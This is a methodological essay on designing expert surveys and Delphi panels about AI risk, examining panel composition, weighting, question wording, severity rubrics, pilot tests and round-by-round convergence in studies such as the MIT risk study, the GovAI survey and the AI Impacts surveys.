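The organisers published this breakdown of the panel. Many people skipped some of the background questions, so each percentage is a share of those who answered that question, rounded to a whole number.

| Question | Answer | Panellists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region (211 answered) | North America | 91 | 43% |
| | Europe | 76 | 36% |
| | Asia | 17 | 8% |
| | Oceania | 15 | 7% |
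| | Middle East | 6 | 3% |
| | Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% |
| | Africa | 2 | 1% |
| | Elsewhere | 1 | under 1% |
| Employer (227 answered) | University | 102 | 45% |
| | Other research organisation | 54 | 24% |
| | Frontier AI company | 9 | 4% |
| | Other company | 30 | 13% |
| | Government | 12 | 5% |
| | Other organisation | 20 | 9% |
| Gender (269 answered) | Male | 184 | 68% |
| | Female | 71 | 26% |
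| | Other | 14 | 5% |

A table like this corrects the misleading impression that a summary can leave. On its public website for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT describes more than 270 international experts, including policymakers from national governments, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and professors from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua. This is consistent with the table, but few readers would guess from it that only 12 people gave government as their employer, or that four in five of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe.

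Missing answers also matter, because sixty-one people, over a fifth of the panel, gave no region. Organisers who recruit from a database could fill many of these gaps from their own records, if they have told panellists that they will.

### Why weighting cannot replace missing people

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. This works fairly well when the group is small but not tiny. For women to count for half of the 255 panellists who gave their gender as male or female, each of the 71 women would need a weight of 1.8. Weighting could change the results, since men were far more optimistic than women in the Pew survey of AI experts.

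Weighting panellists by their region's share of the world's population does not work for Africa. The continent has about 18 per cent of that population, so a proportional share of the 211 panellists who gave a region would be 38. Only two came from Africa, so each would have to count as 19 average panellists.

If one of the two then changed a rating from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, the panel's average would rise by 0.18 points, compared with 0.01 without the weights. Statisticians measure the lost precision with an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is roughly 50, so the weighted answers of 211 people would be about as unstable as the unweighted answers of 50.

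A larger problem is that the weighting uses two people to represent 36 others who never answered. Both passed entry tests based on careers in AI, and there is no reason to expect them to know what a content moderator in Nairobi knows. Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know, so some risks may have had no African rater to weight. If each of the two claimed eight of the 24 risks, about the panel's average, at least eight risks had no African rater.

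World population may not be the right target. It suits value judgements, but for a technical forecast organisers might prefer to match the geographical spread of people with the relevant knowledge, which nobody has measured. Saeri and colleagues suggest "re-weighted sampling" to make future panels more representative. This would help if it means recruiting more people from underrepresented groups before the first round, which is the only real remedy.

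### How many panellists

The MIT organisers set a minimum of ten ratings for each risk, and every risk easily exceeded it. Ten is a low minimum for an average of probabilities, because if one of ten raters changes her estimate from 5 to 95 per cent, the average rises by nine points.

Larger panels give steadier averages, but each added member helps less. When 84 panellists rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years was 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (a rough measure of how much the figure might vary with a different group of raters) of 15 to 28 per cent. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many raters, or 336. Since 31 per cent of the panel claimed to know this risk, finding that many raters would take a panel of almost 1,100. A larger panel recruited in the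 same way would have the same slant, and its narrower interval would make the biased estimate look more reliable than it is.

The better reason for a large panel is to compare groups within it, and nine people from frontier AI companies are too few for that. Environmental harm had 34 raters. If company staff were spread evenly across the risks, one of the 34 worked for a frontier company, which is too few to find out whether the industry and its critics disagree about data centres. Organisers should therefore decide how many people they need in the smallest group they want to report on separately, and size the panel from there.

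The method also limits the size of the panel. Hundreds of people can fill in an anonymous questionnaire, but a facilitator can't lead a useful discussion among that many, so methods that rely on conversation need groups closer to the size of Burgman's workshops.

### Specialists and generalists

Saeri and colleagues let panellists choose which of the 24 risks to rate. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. Letting panellists choose avoids guesses from people who have never thought about a risk. But people often study a risk because it worries them, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have been especially concerned about their own areas.

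Ranking the risks is also harder when partly different groups rate each one. A gap between the scores for environmental harm and cyberattacks, for example, could come from the risks or from the raters. If everyone also rated two or three common risks, the organisers could see which groups tend to give high numbers. They did ask all 272 people to pick up to three risks that most concerned them, which gives a partial check, although concern is less precisely defined than severity.

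Familiarity with a field can make experts more confident in its claims. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, scientists predicted whether other teams could repeat the results of published laboratory studies. They gave at least a 75 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of forecasts within the area the organisers had picked them for, compared with 51 per cent of forecasts outside it. They were also slightly less accurate in their own area, though the difference may be due to chance. Cancer researchers have reasons to believe their field's findings, and AI risk researchers may have similar reasons to believe in the dangers they study.

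Organisers can instead ask generalists, such as superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts but no special training in the subject. Saeri and colleagues decided against this because they thought that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They conceded that their panel's probabilities might be less well calibrated as a result. Organisers who can afford both should recruit both and report each group's answers separately, because a large gap between them is worth knowing about.

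Panellists need an easy way to decline a question. In the replication study, the more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

### Interests and payment

People who know a lot about AI often earn their living from it. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would remove most of those who have seen how a frontier company tests its models, so organisers usually do better to collect declarations of interest and publish a summary. Think-tank staff and academics have interests too, since their grants may depend on how seriously funders take the risks of AI.

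The MIT study's core team declared no competing interests. The paper adds that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy stake in AI, and that anonymous, aggregated answers limit the influence of any individual's interests. Averaging does limit the influence of one person among 272, but it does not correct for an interest that many panellists share. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, and two co-authors list it as their employer. The paper states that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. The disclosure is relevant because the panel rated the finance sector's vulnerability, although two people could hardly have changed the result.

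Many panellists also became co-authors of the paper, which has 188 authors. Organisers can offer co-authorship for free, and it gives people a reason to finish a long survey. It probably appeals more to academics, who need publications, than to a company's security chief, whose employer may not want its name on a paper about catastrophic risk. More than 30 of the co-authors list themselves as "Independent". Some may be freelancers and others may prefer not to name their employer, but readers can't check the interests of either group. Co-authors also benefit slightly if the findings get attention.

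Unpaid panels mostly attract people whose employers let them answer surveys during working hours, and miss others, such as freelance consultants and nurses who work shifts. A fee helps bring these people in, but it also tempts applicants to exaggerate their experience, especially where entry depends on self-reported credentials. Organisers can reduce the temptation by checking a random sample of applicants' claims before the first round and by paying everyone the same amount whether they rate three risks or twenty.

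## Writing the questions

Panellists can only answer the questions in front of them, so even a carefully chosen panel can produce a result that means very little.

### The GovAI survey

The GovAI survey asked experts to rate statements on an agreement scale. In late April 2023 the organisers emailed 92 people, most of them at AI companies, universities and non-profits, and 51 had answered by 8 May. As Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, they wanted to find out which practices already had broad support among experts, as a basis for future standards for "AGI labs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An AGI lab is a company that is trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. (The organisers counted Microsoft and Meta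 too.)

The organisers wrote 50 statements about what these labs should do, based on labs' existing practices, labs' stated plans, proposals in the literature and conversations with colleagues. Respondents had to rate 30 and could skip the other 20. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with a separate "I don't know" option. The median respondent finished the single round in 11 minutes. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, about 45 each, so a typical respondent spent less than 15 seconds on each statement.

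On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement, and only 4.5 per cent of all ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices each had 98 per cent agreement. Only one, that labs should notify other labs before releasing powerful models, did not get a majority. The table lists the five highest and five lowest average ratings.

| Practice (shortened) | Mean rating, −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
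| Assess a model's risks before release | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models before release | 1.8 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 |
| Hire outsiders to attack the model before release (red teaming) | 1.8 |
| Warn people whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
| Notify a government before release | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from other labs examine a model | 0.7 |
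| Don't release models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other labs before release | 0.4 |

Lab staff agreed most strongly, with a mean rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 among academics. Schuett and colleagues found the gap between lab staff and the other groups statistically significant, but their test pooled all the ratings and treated each as independent. Ratings from the same person are related, because someone inclined to choose "strongly agree" will do so for many statements, and there were only 25 lab staff and 13 academics. The evidence for a real difference is therefore weaker than the test result implies, and no single statement showed a significant difference between the groups.

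### Why the agreement means so little

Many of the statements contain a word that makes them hard to reject. Respondents were asked whether labs should take "adequate" measures against espionage, set "appropriate" restrictions on powerful models and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. They can agree with this wording and still disagree about what it covers, such as which models count as "unsafe" in the statement on open-sourcing. The organisers also didn't say when labs should adopt each practice, and they acknowledge that some respondents may have had the present in mind and others the years just before AGI.

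The statements did not include the cost of each practice. An outside audit might take a week or six months and delay a product that earns millions of dollars a day, but respondents could agree with the statement without deciding how much delay they would accept. Some may have considered costs anyway, because the five lowest-rated practices would have a lab warn outsiders, open its model to a rival or hold back its best product. But pausing development is probably the most expensive practice on the list, and it still averaged 1.6. This may be because the phrase "sufficiently dangerous" let each respondent decide when the pause would begin.

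The statements probably also drew more agreement because some came from practices that labs had already adopted or planned. Red teaming was already common at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits. Lab staff who rated these practices were partly rating their own employers' policies. This would help explain why they agreed more than academics did, although lab staff might also worry more about the technology because they work closely with it.

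In May 2025 The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions and publishes evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the paper. Both evaluators rated it highly, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025), but had reservations about the agreement among its respondents. The first evaluator, in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), worried that safety-minded people were over-represented and that abstract agreement was a poor guide to what would happen in practice. A longer extract published by The Unjournal includes the question of whether respondents would still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed product releases.

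The second evaluator, who had what the organisation called a minor conflict of interest, objected that the organisers had taken statements from the labs and then asked the labs' own staff to approve them. The Unjournal extracts also contain a proposal for a written rule on which statements to include, and doubts about the paper's policy conclusions. Schuett and colleagues wrote that labs need to improve their risk management, which may well be true, but a survey about what labs should do can't show how well they are doing it.

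In the original paper, two years earlier, Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, but they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others could work out the details of the practices that had broad support. This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a way to make a shortlist. After 2023, a lab that did no risk assessment before release could hardly claim that experts were divided over the general idea. The same argument is a weaker defence of the claim that experts agree on what labs should do, because most disputes about audits concern who pays, who gets access and who can stop a release.

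### Rewriting a statement with costs

One of the seven statements with 98 per cent agreement is "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." To answer the first evaluator's question, organisers could replace it with a specific case in which a lab has trained a model somewhat more capable than any on the market, and the lab's own tests have found nothing alarming. They could then ask what the lab should do before release. The options below use invented figures.

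| Option | Auditors' access | Delay | Cost to the lab | If auditors find a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No audit | None | None | Not applicable |
| B | The same as a paying customer's | 2 weeks | $300,000 | The lab decides what to do |
| C | The model's internals, and permission to retrain it | 3 months | $5 million | The lab must publish the finding and its response |
| D | As in C | At least 3 months | At least $5 million | The lab can't release until the auditors are satisfied |

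Suppose 50 of 51 respondents would agree with the original statement. If shown the options, 45 might choose B, or they might split fairly evenly between B, C and D. The original statement would get 98 per cent agreement in both cases. A regulator drafting an audit rule would want to know which is true, because in the first case most experts support a cheap check, and in the second about a third want to give auditors a veto.

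The organisers could also find out how much delay experts will accept by showing each randomly chosen group a version of option C with a delay of two weeks, three months or six months. If 70 per cent preferred C to B with a two-week delay but only 30 per cent did with a six-month delay, the length of the audit would matter more to these experts than the principle.

Questions with costed options take more work to write and answer. If each takes a panellist two minutes, as it might, 50 of them would take 100 minutes, and few senior people would finish. Organisers could use short statements to narrow down a long list and keep the costed options for the five or six practices that a decision depends on. They should get the figures from auditors and labs first, because a panellist who thinks the costs are absurd will stop taking the question seriously. They should also include "none of these" as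 an option. Splitting a panel of 51 across three versions of a question leaves 17 people in each group, which is enough to detect only a very large effect.

### Asking whether a measure works

An expert could agree that labs should commission audits while thinking that audits catch very little but do no harm. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked specifically about effectiveness. Their 76 experts rated how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four separate risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Experts could mark a measure as not technically feasible. The researchers also asked each expert for reasons and a preferred combination of up to ten measures.

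Answers vary more in this format. Between 51 and 84 per cent of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that monitoring a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material would be effective. Agreement ranged from 51 to 78 per cent for firm limits set by a third party, which would halt development or release once a model crossed them. Outside audits got 98 per cent agreement in the GovAI survey but at most 87 per cent here. The panels and the exact description of an audit also differed, so the question format can't fully explain the lower figure. But the GovAI format couldn't have shown that a measure may work much better against one risk than another.

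Asking experts for their preferred combination of measures forces them to leave some out, which an agreement scale does not. If everyone picks ten of 27 measures, the average measure will appear in 37 per cent of the combinations. The three measures that Uuk and colleagues single out each appeared in more than 40 per cent. These results are a useful guide to priorities, but a figure only a little above 40 per cent would be close to the average.

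The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. They therefore rated each measure at its best, and their ratings are a poor guide to how, for example, an incident-reporting rule would work at an agency with no staff to read the reports. "Effectively reduce" is also vague, because one expert may take it to mean a 10% reduction in risk and another a 90% reduction. A more exact question would ask by what percentage the measure would cut the yearly chance of a specified harm. Experts would find this harder to answer, and some would refuse, but those who answered would all be estimating the same quantity.

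### How wording moves a forecast

Estimates also depend on wording, and the surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, are a clear example. Since 2016 the group has asked researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when AI will outperform people at everything. It asks some of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both cases it asks respondents to consider what is feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

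A machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, so the two dates should be close. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, put the chance at 50 per cent.

| Answers collected | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

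The 2016 date for occupations, 122 years away, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers were already 21 months old when they were published, and they probably under-represent people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these conferences.

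Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have pushed their dates back. Some may also have thought of occupations as physical work and tasks as mental work, or have read the question about occupations as asking when employers would replace people, despite the instruction not to.

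Organisers could test these explanations one at a time. For example, they could ask a random half of the respondents about the four occupations before asking about all tasks. If that group's date for all tasks was decades later than the other half's, question order would account for much of the gap.

AI Impacts tests how the format of a question affects forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Half of the respondents are asked how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half are asked for the chance that it will arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. A person with consistent beliefs would give equivalent answers in either format. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50 per cent chance within 34 years. Perhaps people take the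 years offered as a hint about what is reasonable, so that mentioning 50 years makes a long wait seem more plausible.

Grace and colleagues reasonably gave the two framings equal weight, since nobody knows which is more accurate. But a reader who sees only the combined date of 2047 can't tell that it lies between two very different answers, so organisers who ask in two ways should publish both results. The trend is probably more reliable than any single date, because the wording stays almost the same from one survey to the next. Even the framing that produced later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022.

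Questions about extinction have produced inconsistent answers. In 2023, one group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their mean answer was 16.2 per cent. A different group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their mean was 19.4 per cent. The second figure should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to such an outcome. The same reversal appeared in 2022. A plausible explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture. In the latest survey the mean for the general question was 18.3 per cent, and the median had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, according to Portfolio. Newspapers that call these figures the chance of extinction leave out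 permanent disempowerment, which may leave everyone alive.

The way people are asked to express a small probability can matter far more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Those who first saw example odds of unlikely events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower, a gap like that between 5 per cent and roughly 1 in 15 million. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be less swayed, but Grace and colleagues still count framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own respondents' forecasts.

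Organisers sometimes word a question well but misstate it when they report the results. For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to disagree, would answer 25 per cent even though she puts that probability at zero. After criticism in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* and elsewhere, the institute restored the original wording in its report and in the post that announced it, *Introducing LEAP*.

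Different studies use the same term for different events. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines can perform more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is much less demanding than a definition that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Forecasts made under the two definitions shouldn't be plotted together as "HLMI", because they predict different events.

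### Severity rubrics

To find out how bad something would be, researchers often take the shortcut of asking how concerned people are about it. Grace and colleagues did this for 11 scenarios, and 86 per cent of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The researchers acknowledge that these answers don't show whether respondents thought the scenario especially disastrous, especially likely or both.

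A severity rubric, a table that defines each level of harm, separates the two by letting panellists give a probability for each level. The MIT organisers used a rubric with five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to institutions. Saeri and colleagues describe the upper levels like this.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
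|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. A cyberattack that cost $40 billion would fall between "severe" and "catastrophic", so each panellist has to decide where to put it.

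This could affect one of the study's main findings, that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A panellist who considers only financial losses might give a 7 per cent chance of losses above $100 billion and a 6 per cent chance of losses inside the gap. Her figure for catastrophe would be 7 per cent if she counted the gap as severe, but 13 per cent, above the 10 per cent line, if she counted it as catastrophic. Nobody knows how many panellists faced this choice or what they did. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the rubric could move individual risks across the line, and that 10 per cent is only a reference level.

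The rubric's columns also don't match each other. At the bottom of the severe level, it equates 100 deaths with a loss of $100 million, or $1 million per death. At the top, it equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. An attack that killed 150 people would get the same rating as one that killed 900,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas of harm, and that panellists may have concentrated on the area easiest to quantify.

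One of the 24 risks, which concerned the welfare of AI systems, didn't fit the rubric because none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI. The organisers told panellists to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Panellists found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. The organisers left the item out of their main chart.

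Most of these problems have simple remedies. Each level should begin where the one below it ends, and the steps should be of similar size, for example ten times as many deaths each time. Organisers should say whether a loss means a single event or the total over the whole period, and whether it covers one country or the world. They should also test the rubric on every risk in the study with a few made-up events, including some near the boundaries. Such a test would have shown that a $40 billion loss falls in the gap between two levels.

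Deciding how many deaths are as bad as the collapse of a democracy requires a value judgement. Saeri and colleagues note that their rubric put a permanent authoritarian takeover on the same level as a million deaths, when 100 million might be a closer match. The organisers made that judgement before the panel saw the first question. Organisers who don't want to make it can report each area of harm separately, but this makes the survey longer.

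### Pilot testing

A pilot test tries out the questions on a few people before the panel sees them. The GovAI survey would have benefited from piloting one statement in particular, which recommended that labs adopt an "enterprise risk management" framework. Although the statement named two examples, 25.5 per cent of respondents answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues concluded that many people didn't know what the term meant and that the survey should have explained it more simply. If a quarter of experts don't understand a statement, a pilot with eight similar people has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one who doesn't.

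The best testers have similar backgrounds to the panellists and did not help write the questions. A specialist in risk management, for example, might easily understand a statement that would confuse panellists from other fields. Each tester reads the questions aloud, restates them in her own words and explains how she reached her answers. Organisers learn more from this than from asking whether the questions are clear, because someone who has misread a question usually thinks it is clear. In a small field, testing the questions on experts may leave fewer for the panel, so organisers may have to rely on junior researchers or people who have just left the field.

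A second trial, with the complete questionnaire, shows how long it takes and whether the answers form odd patterns. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half the amount of inputs such as funding or researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues saw far more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, and they suspect some people misunderstood the question. They had tested questions beforehand, so a pilot doesn't catch everything, but an unexpected cluster of answers at either end of the scale is one of the easier signs of a problem to look for.

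A pilot can also shorten the list. Before their main survey, Uuk and colleagues had 15 people at a conference in California rate 37 possible measures. They then discussed the list at a workshop and ended up with 27, which meant four fewer ratings per expert for each measure they dropped.

Improving a question can make its answers harder to compare with those from earlier surveys. AI Impacts wanted to add work on bias to the examples of AI safety research in its question about how much society should prioritise such research. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents the old version and others the new one, found no significant difference and combined all 1,329 people's answers. A panel of 50 is too small for that check, so its organisers have to settle the wording before inviting anyone.

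## Running the rounds

When the wording is final, the rounds can begin. The MIT organisers ran theirs online, in September, October and November 2025.

### What the MIT panellists saw

In the first round, panellists gave ratings and could add written reasons. In the later rounds, they saw histograms of the ratings and other panellists' comments without names. Saeri and colleagues also put a summary above the comments. The example they published, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, is labelled as AI-written. It starts with the views of panellists who expected serious harm and ends with those of some who found the risk implausible in current systems.

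An AI-written summary saves the organisers a lot of reading, but a slanted one could bias the next round. The MIT organisers guarded against this by letting panellists open the original comments. In the example, there were 12 comments on a risk that 125 panellists said they knew. The histograms therefore covered everyone who gave a rating, but the reasons came from the few who chose to write.

Some panellists clearly read what the others wrote. One dismissed as "hand-waving" the argument that AI bias comes from developers' choices about data and training. Another thought two comments exposed a flaw in the severity question, which didn't specify whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. The panellist's example was a formula that makes some patients' kidneys look healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants. If the alternative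 is a blood test that their insurance won't cover, these patients might do no better without the formula.

The survey software filled in panellists' earlier answers, so they only had to change the ones they had reconsidered. Few people would have entered every answer from scratch three times. For every risk, panellists rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries, and the responsibility of the same seven actors. Someone who rated eight risks, about the average, gave up to 224 ratings and 16 probability distributions.

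Pre-filling panellists' previous answers makes it easiest to change nothing. An unchanged rating may come from a panellist who weighed the other side's reasons and rejected them, or from one who clicked through to the end. Organisers could add a tick box saying "I have reconsidered this answer and want to keep it". Some people would tick it without thinking, but a tick would at least show that they had reached the question.

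Neither the paper nor its 14 supplementary files reports how far ratings moved between rounds, or on which items. This is a serious omission, because Saeri and colleagues justify the rounds as a way for experts to learn from one another and to remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions. Readers who see only the final ratings can't tell whether either happened. The organisers have published their data, so another researcher may be able to find out.

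### Learning and drifting to the middle

Dalkey found that answers converged markedly in most of RAND's experiments. A panellist who moves towards the others may have learned something, for example from a comment about an attack she hadn't heard of. Or she may have seen that most people chose 10 per cent, doubted herself and moved from 30 to 20 without learning anything about the risk.

The table gives five invented estimates, in per cent, of the chance of some disaster. In the "drift" column, everyone moves halfway towards the first-round median. In the "learning" column, the other panellists reconsider their estimates after panellist D describes evidence they lacked.

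| Panellist | First round | Second round: drift | Second round: learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 25 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| D | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| E | 60 | 35 | 40 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Mean | 21.6 | 15.8 | 28.6 |
| Highest minus lowest | 58 | 29 | 20 |

The spread of answers shrinks whether panellists learn from each other or merely drift towards the median, so a narrower spread is no evidence of learning. A shift in the median is a more useful sign, because drift towards the median leaves it where it is. This is only a rough test, since a confident but mistaken comment can also move the median, and panellists may learn things that confirm it and leave it unchanged.

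Drift alone can change the mean, which fell from 21.6 to 15.8 because the highest estimates had the furthest to move. The MIT study's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are means, so drift could have changed them even if nobody learned anything. Organisers should therefore publish the mean, median and spread for every round.

Results can also shift because people drop out between rounds. Suppose 100 people rate a risk in the first round, and 20 put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent while 80 put it at 10 per cent. The mean is 18 per cent. If half of the group that said 50 per cent drop out, the mean falls to about 14 per cent, although nobody has changed an answer. Organisers can check for this by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed. They should measure changes of mind only among the people who stayed.

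Panellists' reasons for changing a rating can also help organisers tell learning from drift towards the group. Organisers can ask everyone who changes a rating to explain why, then have two readers sort the explanations without seeing which way the ratings moved. A panellist who cites a fact or an argument from someone else's comment has probably learned something, while one who writes that she was out of line with the group has drifted. The check is imperfect because people can invent a reason afterwards.

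An experiment would be more convincing. Organisers could show a random half of the panel only the ratings, and show the other half the comments as well. If both halves converge equally, the comments probably aren't causing the convergence. The MIT panel was large enough to do this for its most popular risks, but not for its least popular ones.

### Sackman's attack

Dalkey had already compared the two kinds of feedback. According to Sackman, Dalkey found in 1969 that showing panellists the group's median produced as much agreement as showing the median with reasons. Sackman took this as evidence that Delphi produces "specious" consensus. He thought panellists treat the median as the correct answer because they know the organisers will publish it as the group's best estimate. He counted agreement as authentic only if it came from new information and open argument.

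His main analogy is an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. People in a dark room looked at a fixed point of light, which seems to move because the eye has nothing to compare it with. They estimated how far it had moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three who could hear one another's answers. Each group's estimates soon converged, although the light had never moved.

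The analogy fits some Delphi questions better than others. People in Sherif's dark room had no evidence to share, so they could only copy one another. A panel estimating how often criminals already use AI in phishing may include someone who has investigated such attacks, and the others can learn from her. A panel estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is more like the people in the dark room, because no member has seen one.

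Sackman also objected to how Delphi studies treat dissenters. Often, only panellists with unusual answers had to justify them, and holdouts might give in just to spare everyone another round. He wanted organisers to challenge the people who conformed instead. He also complained that most organisers didn't publish the spread of first-round answers, and the MIT study, 52 years later, didn't either.

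Sackman anticipated the defence that Delphi was only meant to explore a vague subject, not to be science. He mentioned a 1973 study of multinational computer systems whose organisers called it closer to structured brainstorming with noted thinkers than to scientific prediction. He could accept that use, but he objected that other organisers published their results as balanced expert opinion. Organisers of a policy Delphi can use this defence fairly easily because they aim to collect arguments, but organisers who publish probabilities can't.

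Some of Sackman's claims went further than his evidence. He had examined about 150 studies, but he admitted that he hadn't surveyed all the applications of Delphi, and that he had suggested but not proved that most of their results were unreliable. He still recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

### Does Delphi beat a meeting?

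The early experiments had mixed results. In Dalkey's, anonymous groups were slightly more accurate than groups that met, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In 1966, Campbell had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups did significantly better. Sackman called this comparison a straw man, because the groups that met had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator. In Farquhar's 1970 experiment on estimates for a complex software project, the groups that met did substantially better. Sackman concluded that neither method was better in general and that researchers should combine the two.

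Rowe and Wright (1996) use "process loss" to mean a group performing worse than it could, for example because its members communicate badly. Their 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the studies that had compared Delphi with other methods. A "statistical group" here means people who each answer once, alone, and whose answers the researchers then combine.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
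|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The first comparison is fairly strong. If Delphi were no better than a statistical group, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided studies less than 1 per cent of the time. The second is much weaker, because a method with no advantage would win at least five out of six about 11 per cent of the time. Counting wins also ignores the size of each win, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study in which Delphi lost.

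Rowe and Wright's count is a partial answer to Sackman. If panellists only drifted to the median, the group's median would be no more accurate after the last round than after the first. But in studies that used means, Delphi might have done better because a few extreme answers drifted towards the median. An organiser could get much of that benefit by taking the median of a single round. The review also found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods.

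The findings of these studies are also hard to generalise to expert panels on AI. The review warns that the laboratory versions differed from the original Delphi idea in important ways, including the panellists' expertise and the feedback they saw. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there were few validation studies and that these often left out relevant details. The evidence supports using several rounds when panellists have different information to share, but offers much less support for using them to make speculative estimates more accurate.

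### Discussion under the IDEA protocol

In a written Delphi, the panellist who asked which kind of harm to count could get an answer only in the next questionnaire, about a month later, and not at all if she asked in the last round. The IDEA protocol lets panellists settle such questions in a live discussion between their two private estimates.

SaferAI tried this in a small pilot before its larger study of cyber risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop on how much a language model would help criminals create malware. Experts answered the same question five times, each time for a more capable model. They had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write an estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half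 minutes to revise.

The organisers kept the groups small because some members' opinions tend to go unused in larger ones. Even so, with nine experts in two groups, each person had about a minute to speak per question. The organisers also put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, which reduces the pressure to defer to a boss.

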